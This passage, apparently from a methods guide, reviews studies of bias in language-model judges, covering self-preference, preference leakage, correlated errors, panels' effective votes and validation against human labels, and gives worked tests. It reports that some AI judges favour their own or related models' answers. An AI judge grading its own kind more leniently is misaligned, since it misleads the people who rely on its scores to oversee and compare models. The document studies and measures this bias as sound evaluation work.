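One proposed cause of self-preference is self-recognition. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models better at identifying their own summaries also favoured them more. Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked nine judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. On IFEval, the difference was much smaller (1.16 against 1.09). These results don't prove that recognition causes the bias, because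 a judge may both claim an answer as its own and pass it simply because the answer appears correct.

Another explanation for self-preference is familiar wording. A text has low perplexity for a language model when the model assigns high probabilities to its words. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for it, and earlier work found that judges prefer such text. If familiarity were the whole explanation, self-preference would disappear among outputs with similarly low perplexity. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs in the lowest quarter of perplexity and found that the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, though it was close to 1 on the other two benchmarks. The judges' own outputs were too rare in the higher quarters for a useful comparison.

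Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having models choose items rather than write text. Ten models each chose 20 items from the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, and repeated this 30 times. A simple classifier could identify the model from its choices 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one.

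Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. The average advantage was 0.003 points after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. This suggests that much of the self-preference found elsewhere depends on style, or on the reasoning in written answers. But the judges differed widely, so the average does not show that each one was impartial.

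Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had supposedly made each selection. On average, the judges scored selections 0.43 points higher when the label was "your own selection" than when it was "another language model", whether or not the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label. For research proposals, the same labels changed the overall score by 0.2 points out of 10, but lowered the score for feasibility.

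This seems to conflict with the clinical study, where showing names slightly weakened self-preference, but the labels were different. Ansari and colleagues gave the name of every author, and a model may not connect a product name with itself. The other names may also influence its judgement. The phrase "your own" identifies the work as the judge's without relying on a name. A judge that improves a draft in several rounds often receives its own work described this way, so whoever sets up the evaluation should remove such phrases as well as names.

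### Why the studies disagree

The two studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Pombal and colleagues divide the judge's rate on its own wrong answers by its rate on others' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first and report the result as a share of the first. If the ratio is R, that share is 1 − 1/R. The table applies both measures to results from the two studies.

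| Judge and task | Own wrong answers accepted | Others' wrong answers accepted | Ratio | Share that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20 | 95% |
| GPT-5, IFEval | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.5 | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 1.6 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 1.6 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 1.0 | 1% |

A drop of 89.6% leaves 10.4%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.1. The twelve IFEval ratios also average about 1.1. The study famous for explaining self-preference away and the one famous for a ratio of 20 therefore agree quite well on ordinary cases. (The correspondence is rough, since "accepted" means a pass in one study and a preference over a better answer in the other.)

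The studies also tested different models. Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested judges from 2024 or earlier, many of them small, and the larger ones tended to keep more of their self-preference after the swap. Ansari and colleagues tested much newer models and found a bias in every one. Their clinical answers also gave the judges more style to respond to than the story ingredients did. The format of the verdict matters too, since on IFEval Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons than in yes-or-no criteria or single scores.

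I think self-preference is real but varies too much to correct with a standard figure. A ratio published for one judge on one task is weak evidence about another judge or task.

### What reduces it

The safest remedy is a judge unrelated to any of the models it grades. Panels of judges from different model families reduce the bias but don't eliminate it. If only a related judge is available, it should grade each answer against specific criteria instead of choosing between two answers. Pombal and colleagues reduced self-preference by dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed, though this changes what the evaluation measures.

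Asking the judge to reason for longer has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that it lowered the harmful rate, but when Roytburg and colleagues added their swap, the benefit was inconsistent and some Qwen judges became more biased. More reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, but also raised its self-preference ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6. The extra reasoning seems to have removed more of its mistakes about other models' outputs than about its own.

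Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated bias from the judge's scores. This is reasonable if the new answers resemble those used for the estimate. The tester needs a new estimate whenever the task, prompt or model version changes.

### A test to run

The following test combines the swap with an outside judge. It needs questions with a trusted answer key and pass-or-fail verdicts.

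1. Collect answers from the judge's own model and from several unrelated models of similar strength. Keep the questions that the judge's model and at least one other model got wrong, and pair their wrong answers. Pairs with the same wrong final answer are best. If there are too few pairs, use harder questions.

2. Remove names and phrases such as "your previous answer". Have the judge grade each answer in a separate call, with the same prompt and material as in the real evaluation. The key used to select the pairs must stay hidden unless the judge will normally see it.

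3. Count the pairs in which the judge passes only its own model's answer (call this number m) and those in which it passes only the other answer (n). Without self-preference, and if the answers are equally hard to judge, m and n should be about equal. The test statistic is z = (m − n) / √(m + n), and a value above 2 or below −2 is unlikely to be chance.

4. Give the same pairs to a judge unrelated to any of the authors. If it also passes more of the wrong answers from the first judge's model, those answers are probably harder to catch. Subtract its difference from the first judge's.

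Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, the judge passes both answers in 30, only its own model's answer in 35, only the other model's in 15, and neither in 120.

| | Own model's wrong answers passed | Other models' wrong answers passed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge being tested | 65 of 200 (32.5%) | 45 of 200 (22.5%) | 10 points |
| Unrelated judge | 50 of 200 (25%) | 44 of 200 (22%) | 3 points |

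For the judge being tested, z = 20 / √50 = 2.8, so the 10-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Subtracting the unrelated judge's 3 points leaves an estimated self-preference of 7 points. A paired t-test on the corrected differences for the 200 pairs would test whether those 7 points could be due to chance.

The last step is to convert the result into points on the reported score. If the judge's model gets 30% of the real questions wrong, an extra 7% of those wrong answers will pass, which adds 0.30 × 7 = 2.1 points to its pass rate. That would explain all of a reported 2-point lead over a rival, but only about a fifth of a 10-point lead. The tester should also repeat the procedure with pairs of correct answers, because a judge can also favour its own model by failing fewer of that model's correct answers.

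With 200 pairs, the test in step 3 has about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, provided the judge gives different verdicts on about a quarter of the pairs. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 pairs. So if a small test finds no difference, that is not evidence that the judge is impartial.

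## Checking for shared training and shared mistakes

A judge from another company avoids the most obvious form of self-preference, but it may still not be independent of the model it grades, because their training may overlap. For example, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Decider, which Perplexity made by further training a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The released training code also uses an OpenAI model to label some of the data. A tester who compared only company names would accept Decider as an outside judge for both Qwen and GPT models.

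Shared training can bias a judge's verdicts if the judged model has picked up a style that the judge rates highly (preference leakage) or if both models make the same mistakes (correlated errors). Correlated errors also occur between models with no known connection.

### Preference leakage

Developers often train a small model, the student, on answers from a stronger one, the teacher. If the teacher or one of its relatives then acts as the judge, the student may score well simply because it writes like its teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish three relationships between teacher and judge:

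- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developer fine-tuned the other model or trained on its output.
- They belong to the same model family, like two versions of GPT.

The student itself can come from any company.

To measure the bias, Li and colleagues had three teachers (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from base models because instruction training might already have included text from some other teacher. The teachers then judged pairs of answers from these student models to open-ended questions in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

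For each student in a pair, the leakage is:

leakage = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

The average is over the two teachers, and the leakage score is the mean of the two students' values. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in 40%. The average is 50%, so the value for GPT-4o's student is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%. If there are no ties, the value for Gemini's student is also 20%, and so the leakage score is 20%. When the students are evenly matched, as they are here, the score equals the gap in percentage points between the win rates that the two judges give the same student.

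| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A gap of 20 points or more between two judges is enough to reverse most rankings. But the score only compares the judges with each other, so it shows that each favours its own student more than the other judge does, not which judge is closer to the truth. The near-zero result for GPT-4o and Llama therefore doesn't rule out bias. If the two have similar preferences, each may favour both students equally, and only a third judge or human labels would reveal this.

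Li and colleagues varied the relationship between judge and student for one pair of models, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. To test inheritance, they had these students write the training answers for a second generation. The original teachers still favoured the models trained by their own students, by 19.3% with the same prompts as before and by 22.3% with new ones, so the extra generation removed little of the bias. A model can therefore have a judge's style even if its developer never used that judge.

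Bias was weaker when the judges were other models from the teachers' families instead of the teachers themselves. The score fell to 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The older judges were also weaker models, so part of that drop may come from noisier verdicts rather than a more distant relationship to the teachers.

The score was 23.6% when the students learned from the teacher's answers and 5.2% when they learned from its preferences between pairs of answers (direct preference optimisation). When Li and colleagues mixed the teacher's answers with other text, the bias grew with the proportion of teacher answers, and they found no safe threshold.

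The judges don't seem able to identify text from their student models, as they did about as well as guessing when asked to. Yet the students' texts do differ in detectable ways, since a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Much of the difference is in style and layout. In a later test with a Gemini 2.0 judge, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. Removing their formatting had nearly the same effect. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions, where style matters less.

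However, rewriting does not reliably fix the problem. Li and colleagues also collected human-labelled comparisons, each with one answer from a student of GPT-4. They measured how often the judge gave the student a win when people had given it a loss, minus how often it did the reverse. This difference was 17.8 points at first, 18.7 after paraphrasing, and 18.3 with a warning in the prompt. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it only to 15.6. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples worked best, lowering it to 7.3.

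There is little evidence about the size of the effect on public leaderboards. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on text from GPT models, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge, than on a leaderboard based on human votes, but three models are too few for a general estimate. Developers seldom disclose whose text they trained on, so a tester often can't rule the problem out by reading documentation. A tester can check for it by having two judges, known to have been trained on text from different models, grade the same answers. If one model's lead over another changes a great deal between judges, neither judge's figure is safe to report alone.

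### Correlated errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Models that picked at random among the three wrong options would agree one third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

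Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

In regressions on Helm data, agreement between two models was only 2 percentage points higher when they shared a company, but about 13.5 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy went with about 5 points more agreement, a shared company with 7 and a shared base architecture with 8. Strong models thus tend to share mistakes even when they come from different companies, which is awkward for testers, who prefer strong judges.

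One third underestimates chance agreement, though, because models choose some wrong options more often than others. Suppose one option accounts for 70% of all wrong answers and the other two for 15% each. Two unrelated models that both answer wrongly would then agree 0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 54% of the time. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore estimate chance agreement from the wrong answers of all the other models they tested. Against a baseline like that, part of the 60% would be attributed to a commonly chosen wrong option instead of a similarity specific to the two models. If every model chooses the same wrong option, the judge will still pass a wrong answer, and choosing another judge won't help.

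### How shared mistakes change a score

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the model it judges answers 60 correctly. Suppose also that the judge is wrong only on questions the model also gets wrong. Without an answer key, the judge passes any answer that matches its own.

| Who is right | Questions | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 60 | Pass |
| Only the judge | 20 | Fail |
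| Neither, same wrong answer | 20 × agreement | Pass |
| Neither, different wrong answers | 20 × (1 − agreement) | Fail |

The pass rate is therefore:

pass rate = 60 + 20 × agreement

A model that is right on 60% of questions scores 67% when its agreement with the judge on wrong answers is 1/3, 72% when it is 0.6, and 78% when it is 0.9. The judge accepts every correct answer in all three cases (100% sensitivity), but the share of wrong answers it rejects (its specificity) falls from 83% to 70% to 55%. Two equally accurate models can therefore score six points apart, as in the last two cases, because one shares more of the judge's mistakes.

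A model stronger than the judge, by contrast, gets a score that is too low. Suppose it answers 90 of the 100 questions correctly, including the 80 that the judge can answer. The judge fails the other 10 correct answers because they differ from its own wrong answers. Both are wrong on the remaining 10 questions, and with agreement of 0.6 the judge passes 6 of those answers. The model therefore scores 86% instead of 90%. The weaker and stronger models are actually 30 points apart (60% and 90%), but the judge's scores put them only 14 points apart (72% and 86%).

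In general:

pass rate − true accuracy = share where both give the same wrong answer − share where only the judge is wrong

When a judge's answers replace the answer key, the judge tends to overrate weak models, because there are many questions that both get wrong, and to underrate strong ones, because there are more questions that only the judge gets wrong. Kim and colleagues used leading models' answers this way on Helm and found that the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The judges often overrated models from their own company the most.

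The overrating also depends on the two models failing on the same questions. If the 80% judge and the 60% model made mistakes independently, both would be wrong on only 8 of 100 questions, and only the judge would be wrong on another 12. If they gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both missed (agreement of 0.6), the judge would pass 53% of the model's answers, fewer than the 60% that are correct. The calculation applies most directly to a judge that grades from memory, without an answer key or the judged model's working.

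A tester can check a particular pair of models for shared mistakes using questions with known answers. The judge answers the questions itself, and the tester calculates the two shares in the formula above for each judged model. With 50 questions that both models get wrong, the 95% margin of error on an agreement of 0.6 is about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 0.6 from 0.9 but not from 0.7.

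### Similarity and the judge's scores

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of overlap in one measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option. To calculate it for a question, multiply the probabilities that the models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

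expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than would be expected from their accuracy, and 1 means they agree completely.

With four options, the judge with 80% accuracy and the model with 60% have an expected agreement of 0.48 + 0.08/3 = 0.507. If each model puts all its probability on one option, observed agreement equals the pass rate in the example, so a pass rate of 72% gives a CAPA of (0.72 − 0.507) / 0.493 = 0.43. Pass rates of 67% and 78% give 0.32 and 0.55. CAPA stays well above 0 even when the wrong answers match only by chance, because the models still fail on the same questions.

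Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favour similar models. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge benchmark, in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as right, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

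Across the judges, scores and similarity correlated at 0.84 on average. That figure overstates the bias, because accurate models tend both to resemble a good judge and to deserve higher scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, so similarity accounts for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained. The evidence is correlational, and a model's multiple-choice accuracy may differ from its accuracy in free text. But all nine judges showed a positive correlation, which matches the worked example.

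### A different family or a better judge

A tester may have to choose between a judge from a different model family and a more accurate one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that puts both on the same scale. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

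both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a judge that accepts only 15% of false claims has about the same effect (8.1%).

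The two correlations in this example are measured averages, one for pairs of models from the same family and one for pairs from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, mainly by training simple classifiers (probes) to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. Pairs from different families had a lower correlation, but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of probe, the figure was higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Choosing a judge from another family therefore does little to protect against shared mistakes, though it is still worthwhile when the danger is self-preference or leaked style.

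Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no labels. The tester takes two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and asks both models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, so they share a mistake. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on their rate of shared errors. For example, if both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one, the check gives a rate of 6% when the true rate is 10%. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because without labels those look the same as correct verdicts, so a low rate is not evidence that the models are independent.

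### How many votes a panel is worth

If no single judge is independent, a panel of several might seem safer. Its value depends on how far the members' errors are correlated. Give each judge an error score of 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. Let v be the variance of this score, and r the correlation between any two judges. The average score of k judges has the variance:

(1/k²) × [kv + k(k − 1)rv] = (v/k) × [1 + (k − 1)r]

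For n judges with independent errors, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When the correlations differ between pairs, r is their mean. As the panel grows, n approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine judges from seven families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the mean correlation was 0.391. The panel was therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five judges with the same mean correlation would give 1.95, and no number of them could give more than 2.6.

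Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority vote would be if the judges kept their individual error rates but erred independently. The simulation let error rates vary with item difficulty, so that errors the judges shared only because an item was hard would not count as dependence.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
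| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 7 to 22 points short of the independent prediction, and it never clearly beat its best member.

Some of the MNLI gap comes from the labels. Each correct label is the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. If nine judges all choose a reading that 45% of people share, the calculation counts nine errors, even though the reading may be reasonable. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, whose labels don't depend on this kind of vote.

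The correlation between judges misleads most when their verdicts are unanimous. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) recommends comparing how often judges agree with each other and how often they agree with the truth before treating consensus as evidence. In that study, judges predicted the results of website experiments, and a panel of 16 votes was equivalent to only 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes.

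### Remedies that add little

Adding more judges may do little to solve this problem. On samples of the same three sentence tasks, Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes. When used to estimate how human opinion divides between the possible labels, the same panels were worth 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people.

Asking one judge repeatedly is worse than asking several different judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from Qwen3 judges on a test with deliberately misleading answers. At a correlation of 0.95, five verdicts provide about as much information as 1.04 independent ones.

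How the votes are combined also matters little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement. The best stable method closed 11% of the gap on one task and less on the others. Rewording the prompt or changing the randomness of the output barely changed the number of votes. Step-by-step reasoning raised the mean correlation from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

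Kohli also tried keeping only the best judge from each family. The seven remaining judges were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. If the mean correlation had stayed the same, removing two judges would have reduced the count to about 2.1, so the correlation must have risen, to roughly 0.44. Each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of judges from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

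A judge with a different design may still make the same mistakes as ordinary language model judges. Decider and a similar product, Jev, return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts instead of writing explanations. Rao and Callison-Burch selected each product's most confident errors on criteria with graded levels and checked the verdicts of three ordinary judges on the same items. The three judges repeated 96% of these errors for Jev, when about 50% would be expected from independent judges, and 86.5% for Decider, when 48% would be expected. The caveat about labels applies here too, because where several people had rated an item, most of Jev's confident errors were on items they disagreed about.

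A vote also can't produce a correct answer that no member gave, which limits its accuracy. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on competition mathematics and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of the problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%, so the effective number of votes can understate how often a large panel fails together. Most panels fall short of this limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

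### When a panel does help

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for panels. It compares a panel of three small judges (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4 on three sets of factual questions. The table gives agreement with human graders as Cohen's kappa.

| Question set | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
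| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel outperformed GPT-4 in every comparison and cost seven to eight times less. Its ranking of models also matched human votes in Chatbot Arena more closely than GPT-4's did.

These results are compatible with Kohli's, because the two studies compare the panel with different judges. GPT-4 was a weak judge on this task. Verga and colleagues suspected that it relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference answer, and telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. Compared with its own best member, the panel gained 0.014 and 0.004 on two datasets and lost 0.006 on the third, which matches the near-zero gain that Kohli found. The judges also had reference answers, so most of their errors were probably mistakes in matching an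 answer to the reference. Different models are less likely to share those mistakes than to share gaps in knowledge.

A panel is better at reducing favouritism than at correcting shared mistakes. If one of three judges gives its own model 6 points too many and the other two score it fairly, the average is only 2 points too high. But if all three overrate the model by 6 points because they share its mistakes, the average is also 6 points too high. In the study by Verga and colleagues, the panel's errors varied less from one judged model to another than any single judge's did, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. For a ranking, this consistency matters more than a small gain in overall accuracy.

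The best single judge is also hard to identify until someone has labelled the items. Without labels, a tester might pick a judge as poor as GPT-4 was here, and a panel protects against that. Three to five members are enough, since Kohli's first five judges supplied 90% of the panel's effective votes.

Labels, when available, can help in choosing panel members. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and searched for one or two replacements. In all eight cases, they found swaps that raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the judges' errors more varied. The best swaps removed strong judges that duplicated each other and added weaker ones that made different mistakes. Some of the gain is probably luck, because the same labels were used to choose among thousands of panels and to measure their accuracy.

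Tieman and Markou propose choosing models without labels for the task by measuring how well two models' answers to unrelated prompts compress together. Texts with shared patterns take less space when compressed as one file than as two. By majority vote, groups of five models with dissimilar patterns gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. The tests covered only models that answer questions, so the method has not been shown to help with judging.

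With either method, a panel can still unanimously pass a wrong answer. *JuryProbe* (2026) plants factual errors in texts to find where panel members tend to miss the same ones. When the risk is high, it checks the answers they pass against source documents. This adds evidence the panel did not have, which another vote from a similar model cannot do.

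## Checking the judge against human labels

Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong, so the tester has to compare their verdicts with labels that did not come from a model. This takes a labelled sample, which is a set of answers that each have both a verdict and a trusted label. The labels should come from an automatic test if one exists, and otherwise from people.

### Drawing the sample

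The sample should come from the answers the judge will grade, because the judge's error rates may be quite different on a public benchmark or on another model's answers.

1. Draw answers at random from each judged model separately. Leave out any answers that helped the tester write the judge's prompt, since the judge will probably do better on those.
2. Give the labellers the same instructions, source documents and answer key that the judge receives, but not the author's name or the verdict.
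3. For each judged model, calculate the agreement (the share of verdicts that match the labels), the sensitivity and the specificity.

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) recommend at least three labellers, because if there are only two and they disagree, testers can't tell what a wider group would think. They also ask testers to report who the labellers were, how they were trained and how well they agreed.

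Labellers should not see the judge's verdict or, at first, each other's labels. For SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries, three experts scored every summary, looked at one another's scores and then scored again. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, notes that their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that rise may come from experts correcting mistakes, but people are also swayed by opinions they have seen. A labeller who sees the judge's verdict may be swayed in the same way, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

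The number of wrong answers usually limits the precision, because specificity depends on them alone. In the running example, the judge marks 65% of model A's wrong answers as wrong, and 80% of model B's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the tester needs about 135 wrong answers from each model. That means labelling about 340 answers per model if 40% of them are wrong, or about 1,350 if only 10% are.

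### Why raw agreement flatters

Suppose people label 100 answers, of which 90 are correct, and the judge also passes 90.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the labels on 88 answers, which sounds good but is fewer than the 90 it would match by passing everything.

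Cohen's kappa corrects for this by allowing for chance agreement, which is what the judge would reach if it passed the same share of answers at random:

chance agreement = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

The judge's agreement with the human labels is therefore only a third of the way from chance to perfect. The table shows that the problem is specificity, which is only 40% (4 of 10), while sensitivity is 93% (84 of 90).

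Kappa also has a weakness, which is that it changes with the share of correct answers in the sample. If 98% of the answers were correct and the judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its kappa would fall from 0.33 to 0.14. Kappas from two samples are therefore hard to compare unless the samples have similar shares of correct answers. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on that share, as long as the answers in both samples are equally hard to judge.

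A tester with too few wrong answers may label extra answers that the judge failed, since more of those are wrong. This is fine if the calculation allows for it. Suppose the judge in the table grades 1,000 answers, passing 900 and failing 100, and the tester labels 100 from each group. About 7 of the labelled passed answers and 40 of the failed ones will be wrong. A direct count gives a specificity of 85%, because the judge failed 40 of the 47 wrong answers. But each labelled answer from the passed group represents nine answers, so the 7 wrong ones represent 63, and the estimate should be 40 out of 103, or 39%. The extra labels reduce the margin of error on the specificity only from about 21 points to 18, because most of the uncertainty comes from the wrong answers that passed.

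### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest comparison of agreement with kappa. It covers about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models by ten developers, with randomness set to its minimum and extended reasoning switched off or kept short. The judges compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench has human preferences, JudgeBench has pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. The table shows five of the judges, with each one's rank among the 21 in brackets.

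| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |

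On MT-Bench, every judge's agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than its kappa. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Chance agreement can't explain all of the MT-Bench gap, though. Norman and colleagues put it at about one third, and at that level Gemini's 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, not 0.51. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from ties. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so naming a winner in those cases lowers a judge's kappa but not its agreement. It therefore helps to check how published figures treat ties before comparing them.

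The rankings also changed a great deal between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places from MT-Bench to JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose 12. This is partly because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench are so close that tiny differences decide the order. But the benchmarks also measure different abilities, and a judge can predict which answer people will like without being able to tell which one is correct. With a kappa of 0.283 on JudgeBench, Llama would be a poor choice for grading maths, despite its higher rank on MT-Bench.

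### Repeats, swapped order and harmless changes

A tester can find some of the judge's faults without any labels by checking whether its judgments are consistent. The tester can run the judge again on the same input, swap the order of two answers, or change an answer in a way that should not affect its grade.

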